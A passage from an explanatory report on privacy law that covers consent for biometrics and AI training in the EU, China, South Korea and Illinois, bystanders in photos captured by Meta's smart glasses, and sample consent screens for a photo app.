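The association goes too far, however, when it says that no amount of coercion can transfer a face. A thief who can force someone to reveal a PIN can also hold the phone up to their face. People can change a stolen PIN, but a leaked biometric template may remain useful for years. Compulsory biometrics also exclude some people. The AEPD has warned that face recognition may work poorly for women, people with darker skin and people with facial asymmetry, and that some disabled people can't position themselves for the camera. The association acknowledges that the EU's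 official identity wallet accepts a PIN as an alternative, but regrets the loss of security.

Even if a face scan is necessary for security, people may not be consenting to it freely. A legislature can decide that preventing fraud justifies a compulsory scan and set limits on it, as the AEPD suggested for exams. That would be more honest than asking for consent from people who can't refuse. The European Commission's Digital Omnibus proposal would move in this direction by allowing biometric verification without consent if the data or the means of verification are under the person's sole control. Macro Fit's card might meet that condition, but an app like World's might not if regulators share the AEPD's doubts about who controls data that people can open only with the company's software.

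## What permits a developer to train AI on sensitive data?

A developer needs either the person's specific consent to training or a rule that makes consent unnecessary. In July 2026, China began to require companion-chatbot companies to get separate consent before training on sensitive details in conversations. In August, South Korea passed a law that lets its privacy regulator approve training without consent. In October, the EU's member states backed a change to the GDPR that would let developers train on some sensitive data without consent or a regulator's approval.

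### Why training is a separate purpose

When the photo app turns a selfie into an oil painting, it runs the selfie through a model whose parameters, the numbers that determine its output, are already fixed. Training changes the parameters. The software feeds a picture to the model, measures how far the result is from what the developer wanted, and adjusts the parameters slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this with millions of other pictures. Adjustments made using the selfie remain after the selfie is gone, and they affect what the model produces for every other user.

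Under Article 5 of the GDPR, a company must collect data for specified purposes and can't later process them in ways incompatible with those purposes. Article 6(4) lists what the company must consider before reusing data for another purpose without consent, including the link between the two purposes, the context in which it collected the data, the possible consequences for people, and whether the data are special category data. All of these factors weigh against training AI on a user's question about an antidepressant. The user asked it in private, to get an answer, and it concerns their health. Korea's regulator reasoned similarly about Scatter Lab's use of couples' chats.

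Whether consent to a feature covers a use of data depends on the purpose of that use, not on whether it changes a model's parameters. Some portrait apps ask for a dozen selfies and use them to train a small add-on to the model, so that it can draw that person in new scenes. This is training, but it is also the feature the user asked for, so consent to the feature covers it as long as the company uses the add-on only for that user's pictures. Other companies have staff read old chats to decide what the next model should do better. This adjusts no parameters, but it uses the chats to improve the product rather than to answer the people who wrote them.

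### What chatbots do by default

Nearly all consumer AI products in mainland China train on user data by default and let people opt out, according to the Geopolitechs newsletter article *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?*, which covers a December 2025 draft.

In late 2025, the best-known American chatbots generally required users to opt out if they didn't want their chats used for training. OpenAI trained on conversations from personal ChatGPT accounts unless the user turned off a setting called "Improve the model for everyone". Google used Gemini chats to improve its models unless the user turned off the setting that saved their activity. Anthropic had not trained on ordinary consumer chats by default, but that autumn it asked Claude users to accept new terms on a screen where the training switch was already on. None of the three companies trained on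 business customers' data by default.

Under the Planet49 judgment, a switch that is on by default doesn't count as consent in the EU. A developer that uses one there has to justify the training some other way.

### China's rule for companion chatbots

In China, a provider of AI companion or emotional interaction services needs a user's separate consent to train models on sensitive personal information from the user's conversations, unless a law or administrative regulation provides otherwise. Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) describes this rule, which is in Article 16 of measures that the country's internet regulator and four other authorities published in April 2026. The measures took effect on 15 July and cover services that imitate a human personality to offer the public ongoing emotional interaction, such as virtual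 partners. They also require providers to let users copy and delete their chat history.

The December 2025 draft went much further, requiring separate consent for training on any interaction data, sensitive or not, according to Geopolitechs' translation. Geopolitechs warned that this would make such data "almost impossible to obtain", although real conversations are among the most valuable material for improving a model. The final measures address most of this objection because they no longer require separate consent to train on non-sensitive conversations, such as a chat about films.

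If the warning is right that companies would lose nearly all the data by asking a clear question, most of the people whose chats they now use by default have probably never made a decision about it. These people may not object, since many would ignore the question.

The final rule is less burdensome than the draft but harder to apply. Under the draft, a provider could have treated every conversation alike. Now it has to find the sensitive parts, which may be mixed in with small talk in a companion chatbot. If its filter misses one, the provider trains on it unlawfully. Providers already have some of the necessary software, because the measures require them to respond when a user shows extreme emotions or an intention to commit suicide. A cautious provider would still ask every user for consent or leave all conversations out of training.

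According to Latham & Watkins, the measures exclude several services, including question-answering tools, work assistants and customer service. Article 16 therefore protects someone who tells a virtual partner about their antidepressant, but probably not someone who asks a general assistant about the same pill. The PIPL covers both, and China's voluntary standard on sensitive data calls for a separate consent mechanism for each purpose. Training by default on chats about health seems unlikely to meet that standard. So the measures may change companies' practice more than they change the law.

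Fines under the measures are small, reaching a maximum of 200,000 yuan (about $30,000) only when a violation endangers people's lives or health and causes harm. But these fines apply only where other laws set no penalty, and the PIPL allows fines of up to 50 million yuan or 5% of the previous year's turnover in serious cases.

### Legitimate interests and the Article 9 problem

European developers that don't ask for consent mostly rely on legitimate interests. A developer has to identify a lawful interest, such as building a better model, show that it needs personal data for this, and weigh the interest against the effect on the people concerned. Many developers can make that case for ordinary data. For special category data they also need one of the ten exceptions in Article 9, which don't include legitimate interests.

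Filters remove some sensitive passages but miss others, and under the CJEU's Meta judgment a single passage left in can bring the whole dataset under Article 9. Read literally, the judgment would make it nearly impossible to train a large language model on European text without explicit consent from everyone whose health or beliefs the text mentions, though developers have trained such models anyway.

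On 23 May 2025, Germany's Higher Regional Court of Cologne refused to stop Meta from training AI on public posts by adult users of Facebook and Instagram. The consumer association of North Rhine-Westphalia had asked for an urgent order against the training, which Meta had announced would start on 27 May. The court accepted that Meta had a legitimate interest in the training and could not pursue that interest equally well by less intrusive means. It also took into account that the posts were already public, and that users could object or make them private.

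On Article 9, the Cologne court reasoned that users who post sensitive details about themselves on a public profile have manifestly made them public. For people who appear in others' posts, such as when someone writes publicly about a cousin's depression, the court drew an analogy to a 2019 CJEU judgment on search engines. Under that judgment, a search engine doesn't have to check every page for sensitive data in advance, but it must examine a link when the person concerned asks for its removal. The Cologne court likewise held that Article 9 prohibits processing such incidental data about third parties only after the person concerned has asked Meta to remove the data.

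The analogy with search engines is less convincing because a search engine can remove a link on the day it receives a request, while a developer has no comparable way to remove one person's data from a finished model. A request that arrives after training may therefore achieve little. The ruling also has limited authority, because the court assessed the law only provisionally, in urgent proceedings, and didn't refer the question to the CJEU. It offers little support to a chatbot company that wants to train on private conversations, since users don't make their medication public by mentioning it to a chatbot.

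### The Digital Omnibus

In November 2025, the European Commission proposed legislation to settle the matter, the Digital Omnibus, with one part amending the EU's AI Act and the other amending the GDPR. The AI Act part entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to AKOS's *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a page from Slovenia's communications regulator. The GDPR part is still under negotiation.

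The GDPR part contained two provisions on training. The Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate laws, asked those governments in a note for their views on both. A new Article 88c would confirm that a developer can rely on legitimate interests to develop and operate AI. A new exception in Article 9 would cover sensitive data that remain in the training data although the developer wasn't looking for them. A developer who trains on such data without consent would need both provisions, because Article 88c would supply only the legal basis.

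The governments changed their minds about Article 88c and explicitly opposed it in a compromise text of 15 April 2026. Agence Europe's *EU Council definitively closes door to use of personal data by AI* treated the question as closed. The governments' position was stricter than that of the EU's data-protection authorities, which had supported the article in February on condition that it came with safeguards (Agence Europe, 2026). The authorities were less satisfied with the exception for sensitive data. They wanted its scope clarified, according to *Unpacking the EU Digital Simplification Omnibus*, slides from a privacy professionals' association.

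By September, Ireland had taken over the chair of the Council from Cyprus, and its draft of 3 September included the article again, renumbered 88bis. Under that draft, processing in the context of AI "may be carried out for a legitimate interest of the controller" (quoted in Dunkel, *GDPR Doesn't Need Weakening. It Needs Enforcing*, 2026). A later draft added the right to object, which several countries had asked for. On 21 October, the member states adopted this approach as their common position (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026).

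Cornelißen (2026), in *Daten-Omnibus*, explains how the October text would work. Under Article 88bis, a developer could rely on legitimate interests as its legal basis for processing personal data when developing or operating an AI system or model. That basis would still require it to weigh its interest against people's rights. People could object to any AI processing, whatever its legal basis. Sensitive data could be in the training data only incidentally and as a remnant, so a developer couldn't collect them on purpose. If it found any, it would have to delete them or, if that were technically impossible, keep them out of the model's outputs and away from third parties.

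The photo app's company could probably use this exception to train its restyling model on ordinary portraits, even if some of them show a wheelchair or a headscarf. It could not use the exception to train a face-recognition model on its users' templates, because using the templates would be the purpose of the training. A therapy chatbot's developer could not use it to train on conversations either, since people come to the chatbot to discuss their health. A general chatbot is a difficult case. Its developer doesn't seek out health questions but knows that they will arrive every minute, which makes it hard to call them "incidental".

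An earlier draft excluded data collected through prompts from the exception as it applied to AI development, according to Agence Europe's *Cyprus Presidency of EU Council presents revised proposal on simplification of GDPR*. With that exclusion, a developer would need explicit consent, or another of the existing exceptions, to train on a question about an antidepressant, but could still train on a web page that mentioned one. Without it, a chatbot company could argue that it doesn't have to ask its users for consent. The distinction seems sensible, because a chatbot company can ask its users through their accounts or on screen, whereas a company that collects web pages can hardly contact everybody they mention.

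The October text's proposed Article 25a offers another possible route. Pseudonymised data, in which identifying details have been replaced, would not count as personal data for a recipient who can't identify the people behind it. A developer that buys pseudonymised chats might then need neither a legal basis nor an Article 9 exception. Much depends on whether the developer can identify anyone, and chats are hard to pseudonymise because they contain names, places and jobs in the running text, as Scatter Lab's case showed.

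None of this is law yet, and developers have to work with the current Article 9 until a new law takes effect. Parliament has to agree its own position before negotiations can start, and Ströbele Romero (2026) reports in *EU-Staaten entscheiden über Cookie-Banner, KI-Training und Co* that this should happen in February 2027. In October, the two members in charge were still working through more than 1,500 amendments, and they disagree.

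### Simplification or expropriation

Supporters of the reform mainly argue that it would make Europe more competitive. Ireland's minister of state for European affairs, Thomas Byrne, said the Council's measures would "reduce compliance costs and boost competitiveness and innovation", as White reports. Aura Salla, the conservative who leads Parliament's work on the reform, believes Europe will never have leading technology companies unless it allows them to use data. According to Ströbele Romero, she also wants European data included in trade talks with the United States, so that American companies at least have to pay for it.

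The other argument for an express provision is legal certainty. Developers already rely on legitimate interests, and the provision would end the dispute over whether they may. In June, Truth on the Market's *EU Digital Omnibus Hands the Wheel to the Referee* (2026) criticized the Council's draft for removing this legal basis and moving much of the remaining reform into recitals and guidance, which don't bind companies or courts as an article does.

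The privacy group noyb calls the Council's text a "digital expropriation of Europeans". In *AI* (2026), the group objects that companies could use decades-old chats and social media posts, and data about people who have never been their customers, without asking the people concerned. It expects the largest American companies to benefit most because they have the most data and the capital to use it, while most European companies have neither. It also criticises the Commission for choosing a fast-track procedure without assessing the effect on fundamental rights.

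According to noyb, Article 88bis creates an automatic assumption that the company's interest outweighs people's rights. Cornelißen thinks the company still has to weigh the two case by case. His reading fits the text better, since the article refers to the GDPR's existing provision on legitimate interests, which requires that weighing. But noyb can reasonably reply that if developers can already rely on legitimate interests and still have to do the same weighing, the new article changes nothing, and judges tend to assume that a legislature meant to change something. A court might therefore give AI companies' interests more weight than those of other companies.

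noyb also points out that the safeguards in the article aren't new. The right to object and the duty to take technical and organisational measures apply to this processing anyway. That is a fair criticism of Article 88bis. It applies less to the sensitive-data exception, where the limit to incidental data and the duty to delete do restrict what a developer can do.

Some governments had narrower objections. Latvia warned in written comments, published by the Council of the EU, that an exception for a single technology undermines the GDPR's principle of applying the same rules to every technology. Bulgaria and Estonia agreed. Spain wanted companies to justify any use of real data and to anonymise the data. Germany, Austria and Estonia opposed the Council's position in the final vote, according to *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026). However, noyb counts Germany among the AI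 clause's supporters. Germany's complaints concerned other parts of the package, such as cookies and the protection of trade secrets.

### South Korea's approval system

Korea's National Assembly amended PIPA on 20 August 2026. Before then, according to PIPC's *The PIPA Amendment Bill for AI Development Passed at the National Assembly* (2026), a company that had lawfully collected data under consent or a contract could reuse them for AI only if it obtained separate consent, had another legal basis, or pseudonymised or anonymised the data first. Video and voice recordings lose much of their value when faces are blurred or speech is distorted. Some developers, including those building tools to detect phone scams, had therefore relied on temporary exemptions lasting two to four years.

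According to BKL's *National Assembly Passes PIPA Amendment* (2026), an article-by-article account from a Korean law firm, a company that wants to use the new provisions has to meet three requirements:

1. it would be difficult to develop the technology with anonymised or pseudonymised data;
2. the company processes the data in a secure environment or takes equivalent precautions;
3. the project promotes the public interest, protects people's interests or brings a social benefit, and the risk of unjustified harm to anyone's interests is clearly low.

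The PIPC must then approve the project and can attach conditions. It also decides which parts of PIPA to set aside, including the separate consent requirement for sensitive information. If a project uses such data, the company may have to submit a risk assessment first. The company must mention the use in its privacy policy, and the PIPC publishes the applicant's name and a summary of any assessment. The PIPC must stop the processing if the company obtained approval dishonestly, no longer meets the requirements, breaks a condition, or fails to start within six months without good reason.

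The amendment covers improvements to existing products as well as new models, so a Korean version of the photo app could apply. It would have trouble with the third requirement, because making oil paintings prettier does little for the public interest. However, "social benefit" is a looser test. BKL advises applicants to stress matters such as user protection, accessibility and security instead of business efficiency, and many companies could claim benefits of that kind. The PIPC will determine how strict the system is in practice, and it can use a simplified procedure for projects similar to ones it has already approved.

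The amendment applies only to data that a company collected lawfully, so it would not have permitted Scatter Lab's use of messages about people's sex lives. It also doesn't cover collecting new data or passing data to other companies.

Korea's law lets a developer do more with sensitive data than the EU's proposal would, but only with the regulator's prior approval. A Korean company could deliberately train on people's voiceprints if the regulator agreed. Under the Council's text, a European company could use only incidental sensitive data, but it would decide for itself whether the data were incidental and would hear from a regulator only afterwards, if at all. Prior approval seems to protect people better, provided the PIPC has enough staff to examine applications properly. However, neither system requires the developer to ask individuals for permission, as separate consent would. A Korean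 user would learn about the training from a privacy policy or the regulator's website, which few people read.

The PIPC's chair, Kyung Hee Song, defended the law as a reasonable framework at a time when AI development determines national competitiveness. The law takes effect six months after promulgation, so late February 2027 at the earliest. The government still has to write the detailed rules on safeguards and risk assessments.

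### What withdrawal can remove

When a person withdraws consent, or objects where the company relies on legitimate interests, the result depends on how far the company has processed their data. The company can delete the original chat or picture and leave it out of the next training run. It can also delete copies, labels and face templates made from it, if it recorded their source. If a chatbot takes its replies from a database of real messages, as Iruda did, the company can find and remove that person's messages.

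Each training example slightly changes many of a model's parameters, and later examples change the same ones again, so the developer can't identify which part came from one user. ztfr.eu's *The Digital Omnibus and AI* therefore describes the right to object as largely theoretical once the data have been used to train a model.

When someone withdraws consent, the most reliable remedy is to retrain the model without their data, which can cost millions for a large model. To reduce the cost, researchers have tried splitting the data into parts, training a separate model on each, and combining the models' answers. With 20 equal parts, one withdrawal means retraining one model, at about a twentieth of the cost. But 20 withdrawals spread at random would mean retraining about 13 of the 20 models, and 100 would probably mean retraining them all. Large language models also tend to work better when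 trained on all the data together, so developers have little reason to split it.

Other methods adjust the finished model so that it behaves as if it had never been trained on certain data. They are much cheaper, but it is hard to prove that the information is gone. A model that no longer answers a direct question about someone may still reveal the answer when a user asks in another way.

Lawmakers have begun to accept these limits. The Cypriot draft gave re-engineering a model as an example of disproportionate effort, which would let the developer protect the data instead of erasing them. The October text likewise lets the developer block outputs when deletion is technically impossible. These measures address the most serious danger for someone whose diagnosis ended up in a training set, that a chatbot could reveal the diagnosis to a stranger, but they don't help someone who objects to having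 contributed to the model at all.

The duty to delete also gives developers a reason not to look for sensitive data, since it applies when they find some. The Commission's original proposal would reduce this problem by requiring developers to take measures to avoid collecting such data.

People who withdraw consent can have a claim over the finished model only if the model itself contains personal data. Withdrawal doesn't make earlier processing unlawful, so a company can argue that the training is over and that the model is just a set of numbers. Hamburg's data-protection authority took roughly this view of large language models in 2024. The European Data Protection Board was more cautious that December, saying in an opinion that a model is anonymous only if the chance of extracting personal data from it, deliberately or through ordinary questions, is insignificant. Otherwise the company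 processes personal data whenever it stores or runs the model, and it needs a legal basis for that too.

Regulators can order a company to destroy a whole model, as they did with Everalbum and Alipay. In those cases, the problem affected a large share of the data from the beginning. A regulator would be unlikely to order the same because one user in a million withdrew consent that was valid when they gave it.

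Withdrawing consent works best before training starts. If a developer waits 30 days before adding a chat to a training set, someone who regrets typing a diagnosis has a month to delete it and keep it out of training. After that, turning off permission for training protects only future chats and any that the company hasn't used yet.

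## Who consents for other people in a photo or recording?

The photo app's users also upload pictures of friends, strangers and other people's children. Unlike someone who tells a chatbot about a diagnosis, most of these people will never hear of the app or know that the company has their data. A better consent screen doesn't help them because they never see it. Scatter Lab's chat data raises the same problem, because two people wrote each couple's conversation but only one needed to have installed the app.

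Many companies make users promise in the terms that everyone in their pictures has given permission. Under the GDPR the company has to prove consent, and a user's promise isn't consent from a friend who appears in them. Asking everyone in a photo library directly is awkward too, because the company would first have to find out who they are, which could mean recognising their faces.

### The GDPR exempts the user but not the company

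The GDPR doesn't apply to people who process data "in the course of a purely personal or household activity", so the photo app's user needs no legal basis to take pictures at a birthday party or sort them into albums. But under Recital 18, the GDPR still applies to companies that provide the means for such activities. The photo app's company needs a legal basis for every person in every picture it processes. It can usually rely on legitimate interests to restyle a group portrait. To process face templates, it needs an exception under Article 9, and the user's explicit consent covers only the user's own face.

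The household exemption also has limits for the user. In 2003, the CJEU refused to apply the equivalent exemption in the earlier directive to a Swedish parish volunteer whose web page mentioned a colleague's injured foot, because anyone on the internet could read the page. In 2014, it refused again for a Czech homeowner whose security camera filmed the public street. So someone who posts a friend's portrait publicly, or films passers-by all day, may become a controller too.

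When all the processing happens on the phone, this division of responsibility may leave the friend with no one to complain to, even though software has measured their face. The user is exempt, and the company can argue that it isn't the controller if it never has access to the templates.

### Illinois protects people who never signed up

BIPA requires a written release from the person whose face the company scans, so a friend can't sign it for them. Clayton Zellmer, who had no Facebook account, sued the company over pictures of him that friends had uploaded. The trial judge thought it unreasonable to make Facebook get releases from strangers. In *Zellmer v. Meta Platforms* (2024), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, rejected that reasoning and held that BIPA protects non-users too.

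Zellmer still lost. Facebook had computed a set of numbers from each face and compared it with the templates of users who had turned on photo tagging. The court found that these numbers couldn't identify a non-user, so they weren't biometric identifiers.

BIPA has no household exemption, and its definition of a "private entity" includes individuals. If Samsung's customers, rather than Samsung, control the templates on their phones, a literal reading would require each customer to collect releases from their friends. Courts would probably resist that result, but it shows that the act is poorly suited to tools people use on one another.

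### When a parent has to agree

For online services offered directly to children, Article 8 of the GDPR lets people consent for themselves from the age of 16, and member states can lower this to 13. Below that age, a parent must give or authorise the consent, and the company must make reasonable efforts to verify this. The parent's consent stays valid when the child reaches the age limit, but the child can then withdraw it. China and South Korea require a guardian's consent for children under 14.

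Article 8 concerns children who use the service. A six-year-old in an aunt's holiday pictures isn't using it, so national rules on who can act for a child apply instead. The aunt normally has no authority to act for the child. Even when a parent uploads the pictures, the company can't easily tell which children in them are the parent's own.

American federal law gives less protection to a child in the background of a photo or recording. The Children's Online Privacy Protection Act (COPPA) requires some online services to get a parent's verifiable consent before they collect personal information from children under 13. Under the FTC's guidance, this requirement doesn't cover information about children that adults supply.

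### What a company can do when it can't ask

The simplest answer is not to make face templates, so that nobody's face has to be measured. The photo app could group pictures by date and place, or let users label people by hand. It could restyle only the face the user selects. These options are less convenient than automatic grouping.

Processing on the device gives the friend no more choice than it gives the user, but the friend may mind being sorted into an album less than having their face template leaked or used to train a model.

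The company could also recognise only people who have enrolled. A user might send a friend a link, and the friend could add their own face from their own phone or ignore the request. This gets real consent from the people the app names. But the software has to measure a stranger's face to find out that the stranger hasn't enrolled. The European Data Protection Board gives the example of a hotel that scans arriving guests' faces to spot VIPs who have agreed to this. The system is lawful only if every other guest it scans has consented too. The Board's solution for a building entrance is to start the scan only when someone presses a button, but people in the background of a photo have no similar way to choose whether to be scanned.

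Comparing faces only with those of enrolled people reduces mistakes. Suppose a pair of camera glasses compares 1,000 passing faces a day with 20 enrolled friends, and wrongly matches two different people once in every 100,000 comparisons. The glasses would misidentify a stranger as a friend about once every five days. With a list of a million people and the same error rate, each passing face would produce about ten false matches.

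Finally, the company can delete unmatched faces immediately. This helped Facebook in the Zellmer case, but it wouldn't take the processing outside the UK's rules, because the ICO includes even vectors that exist for a fraction of a second. Immediate deletion is still worth doing, because it harms a stranger much less than keeping the measurement on a phone until someone names the face.

### Face recognition in Meta's glasses

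Meta's Ray-Ban glasses have a camera, microphones and an AI assistant. In February 2026, The New York Times reported that Meta planned to let wearers identify people around them, possibly within the year. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a research and advocacy group, wrote to the FTC the same day to demand an investigation. EPIC (2026) warned that wearers could identify patients at a clinic, worshippers or protesters. It also quoted an internal Meta memo that suggested launching in a "dynamic political environment", when likely critics would be busy elsewhere.

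EPIC argues that the feature would be an unfair and deceptive practice, would appear to violate an existing FTC order against Meta, and would raise serious doubts under COPPA. The unfairness argument seems strongest, because a passer-by has even less chance of avoiding the injury than a customer who didn't read the terms. The COPPA argument is weaker, because when an adult films a playground, the person using the online service is not a child. In an update that April, EPIC (2026) described another letter it had signed with 63 other organisations opposing the plan.

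In a letter of 17 March, Senators Edward Markey, Jeffrey Merkley and Ron Wyden asked Meta how it would get express consent from every bystander whose biometrics the glasses capture (U.S. Senate, 2026). They also asked how, if wearers could upload pictures of people they know, Meta would verify that each of those people had agreed.

In June, Wired found code for the feature, called NameTag, in the glasses' companion app. The security researcher Buchodi (2026) got it to run on a test photo, as described in *Meta's smart glasses companion app ships a complete, dormant face-recognition pipeline*. The app computed a template of 2,048 numbers from the face and compared it with those stored on the phone. When the phone held a matching template, it displayed "Recognized Michel Foucault", the name of the philosopher in the photo. When there was no match, the app saved the cropped face and its template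 in a folder called NameTagsPending, where they remained after a restart.

Buchodi adds that the feature wasn't active for ordinary users, and saw no sign of Meta sending identities to the phone. Engadget's *Wired found code for an unreleased facial recognition feature* reports Meta's reply that it was only exploring such features, had shipped nothing to consumers and had made no final decision, and that "we are not building a central face database". *Meta pulled facial recognition code from its smart glasses app* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Meta removed the code a day after Wired's report and denied that the timing was related. The code had been in the app since January.

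Meta's promise not to build a central database has some value because such a database would let the company itself track people. But the promise still allows what the code did, which was to store faces on each wearer's phone. The code left no file when it recognised someone, but instead of deleting unmatched faces, it kept a record of everyone it didn't recognise. Those are the people least likely to have agreed to anything.

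### Bystanders as training data

Meta's smart glasses raise a consent problem even without face recognition. In early 2026, two Swedish newspapers reported that workers in Kenya were labelling footage from the glasses, including sexual content, to train Meta's AI. Meta ended the labelling contract less than two months later (Cole, 2026, *Senators Demand Meta Answer for 'Pervert Glasses' Following 404 Media Investigation*). More than 70 people have sued Meta, claiming it exposed their intimate images to such workers. The plaintiffs say they often didn't know their own glasses had captured these moments (Yildirim, 2026, *Senators Launch Inquiry Into Meta's 'Pervert Glasses'*). Meta had advertised the glasses as "built with privacy at their core" (Gioino, 2026, *Meta promised it wouldn't spy on you with its AI smart glasses*).

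On 4 March, 35 members of the European Parliament asked the European Commission what it would do to make Meta comply with the GDPR's rules on consent and transfers abroad. Their question, *Privacy risks and GDPR compliance issues linked to Meta's smart glasses* (Dibrani, Fritzon and colleagues, 2026), notes that Meta says it anonymises faces, while the newspapers' sources suggest that it can't guarantee this. National authorities, not the Commission, have the power to fine Meta under the GDPR, and Ireland's is the lead authority for Meta.

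The members also asked for an assessment of how changes to the GDPR would affect people's privacy, which may matter more to bystanders. Under the Council's text on AI training, Meta could argue that a stranger's nudity in a wearer's video is incidental sensitive data. The stranger could object only if they knew about the video.

Wyden and Markey opened a new inquiry in late October. Their letter, which Cole quotes, treats using intimate images for AI development as an invasion of privacy when the people in them haven't consented, "as is inherently the case for most bystanders". The senators accept that staff may review images to provide a service that the person depicted knowingly requested. This distinguishes providing a feature from training, but also requires that the person who requested the feature be the person in the picture. The senators also asked which images Meta uses for training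 and whether people can have their data deleted. *Senators send stern letter to Meta over privacy risks* (Mangalam, 2026) reports that Meta had until 25 November to answer.

### A light is a notice

Meta's main protection for bystanders is a light on the frame of its glasses that blinks during recording. Fortune (2026) reported in July that the glasses already disabled the camera when someone covered the light, and that Meta was updating the second generation to also disable it when someone tampered with the light. Meta considers the light an appropriate warning and thinks a loud shutter sound would be impractical.

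These changes should make secret filming harder. But a light can at most show a passer-by that the camera is on, not whether the video will stay on the phone, train a model or go through face recognition. The passer-by can respond only by walking away, which someone working behind a counter can't do. Silence and inactivity can hardly count as a stranger's consent if they don't count even for users, who have a settings menu.

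### Where asking works

Consent can work among people who can talk to each other. Someone wearing a recording device can ask friends at dinner before recording, and an employer can ask before a meeting whether anyone objects to transcription, although employees may not feel free to object. About a dozen US states, including California and Illinois, prohibit recording a private conversation unless everyone in it agrees. A parent can decide for a child whose face appears, if the company knows whom to ask.

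Consent can't protect strangers in the street. The senators point out in their first letter that a wearer may pass thousands of people in a day. No interface could ask all of them for consent, and a company that treated them as having agreed would be pretending. Limits on use can protect them if they apply whatever the wearer has accepted: no recognition of people who haven't enrolled, no training on recordings of bystanders, and no stored templates for unmatched faces.

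The main objection to such limits is that face recognition could help blind people, as the senators acknowledge. That is a good reason to allow recognition of enrolled friends and colleagues, but a weaker one for everybody else, since sighted people don't know strangers' names either. Even a feature limited to enrolled people has to measure strangers' faces briefly, so in Europe it would probably need a new legal exception that requires those measurements to be deleted immediately.

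Some limits of this kind exist, such as BIPA's ban on selling biometric data. The EU's AI Act bans AI systems that build face-recognition databases by indiscriminately collecting faces from the internet or security cameras, but it doesn't mention glasses. Someone also has to check that companies follow these limits. Outsiders could find NameTag because its code was on people's phones, but they can't see what Meta does with footage on its own servers.

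## How can a product ask for consent that meets the standard?

The photo app's users currently make three decisions with one tap: whether to accept the contract, whether to let the company make face templates, and whether to let it train on their pictures. The app could instead ask each question when it becomes relevant, and keep working if the user says no. The company also has to build internal systems that send refusals to its training software, because otherwise they have no effect.

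### Accepting the terms

When someone first opens the redesigned app, they see this screen:

> **Before you start**
>
> Our Terms of Service are the contract between you and Example Ltd. You need to accept them to use the app.
>
> Our Privacy Policy explains what we do with your data. You can read it here, but you don't have to accept it.
>
> Buttons: "Accept the terms" and "Leave"

The tap now only accepts a contract, which is enough for the company to restyle an ordinary portrait. The screen doesn't ask for consent, so it avoids the European Data Protection Board's objection to obtaining consent through the same action as acceptance of the terms. Users can also read the privacy policy without approving it, as the Turkish board recommends.

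The app doesn't need access to the whole photo library yet. Android and iOS both offer a photo picker, a window where the user chooses a picture and the app receives only that one. A user who wants a selfie turned into an oil painting can share just that selfie.

### Asking about faces

The second request appears when the user first opens an album called "People":

> **Group your photos by person?** Example Ltd would measure the faces in your photo library and make a face template from each one. Face templates are biometric data. We need them to tell people apart, but a thief could use them to recognise you elsewhere. We would use the templates only to group your photos, and would keep them on our servers until you turn grouping off, or for 12 months after you last open the app. You can turn grouping off at any time at the top of this album. If you say no, the rest of the app will work as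 it does now. **[Yes, I consent to this use of my biometric data]** **[No, don't group my photos by face]**

The request names the company, the data and a single purpose, so consent can be informed and specific. It states the storage period, as the CJEU's Orange Romania judgment and the Illinois act require, and uses the word "biometric", which was missing from Amazon's and L'Oréal's notices. Chinese law requires the company to explain why it needs the data and what the risk is, and Korean law requires it to explain the effect of refusing. Clicking "Yes" is an express statement, so the consent is explicit. For Illinois, the company could relabel the button "I sign and consent" to make the intention to sign clearer.

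This is a lot of text for a phone. The Board accepts layered information on small screens, so some of it could go behind a link. But if the company's name or the purpose appears only in a deeper layer, the company will struggle to prove that the user was informed, unless it can show that the user opened that layer. The company also has to name any other company that wants to rely on the same consent, but not a hosting firm that only processes data on its behalf.

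The app must not measure any faces before the user answers, so it cannot prepare the albums in the background to show a tempting preview.

The accept and refuse buttons should have the same size and colour and appear on the same screen. The GDPR doesn't mention button sizes, but the Board considers consent invalid if any inappropriate pressure or influence prevents people from exercising their free will. In January 2022, France's data-protection authority announced fines of €150 million for Google and €60 million for Facebook because users could accept cookies with one click but needed several to refuse them. The refuse button should also let people refuse for good, which "Maybe later" doesn't.

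A company can check whether people understand its consent wording before launching a product. In one of the Board's examples, a company shows new consent texts to panels of customers, asks what they understood, and revises the texts until the panels find them clear. It keeps a report of the tests as evidence. Checking the wording this way seems especially useful in the United Kingdom, where the test of consent is now objective.

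Even perfect wording gets consent only for the user's own face, not for the friends and strangers in the library.

### Asking about training

The app can ask about training after the user has received their first painting and has some idea of what the model does:

> **May we train our painting model on your portraits?**
>
> Example Ltd would keep a copy of each portrait you restyle, for up to 12 months, and use it to improve the model for everyone. Our staff may look at some of them. Portraits can reveal things like your health or religion. We won't use your face templates for this.
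>
> Saying no won't change your paintings. If you say yes, you can change your answer later on this screen in Settings. We would then delete our copies, but we can't remove what a model has already learned from them.
>
> You can choose "Yes, I consent to this training" or "No, don't train on my portraits".

Both options start unselected, and if the user closes the screen without choosing, the company treats that as a no. The Board approves of a similar request, in which users can tick an optional box that says "I consent" to let a software company use crash reports for improvements. Portraits are more sensitive than most crash reports, so the company needs to explain more in its request.

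The company doesn't need separate consent for staff to look at the pictures if they do so only to train the model, but the request should mention it because many people would care. *Are strangers reviewing photos from your Meta glasses?* (The News International, 2026) reports that a single setting on Meta's AI glasses, "Store visual data from AI experiences", determines whether Meta stores images, has people review them and trains its models on them. *How to stop Meta training its AI models* (Bell, 2026) also links the setting to human review. A single setting isn't necessarily bundling, because storage and review can both be steps in training. It would be bundling if Meta also stored the images for an unrelated purpose, because users couldn't agree to that purpose without also agreeing to the training.

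### After a refusal or a change of mind

If the user refuses face grouping, the "People" album can show the message "Face grouping is off. You can still sort photos by date, place or your own labels." A button below the message lets them turn it on later. The app has to store the refusal because Chinese rules prohibit companies from frequently asking again.

If the user agreed, a switch appears at the top of the same album with one sentence: "Turning this off deletes your face templates and these albums, but not your photos." The Board expects people to be able to withdraw consent through the same interface where they gave it. Consenting took one tap, so withdrawing should too, without an extra page of reasons to stay. If the company worries about accidental taps, it can show an "Undo" button for a few seconds.

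Morgan Lewis reports that China's national standard on sensitive data encourages companies to tell people how withdrawing consent may affect them. The sentence next to the switch explains this without pressing them not to withdraw.

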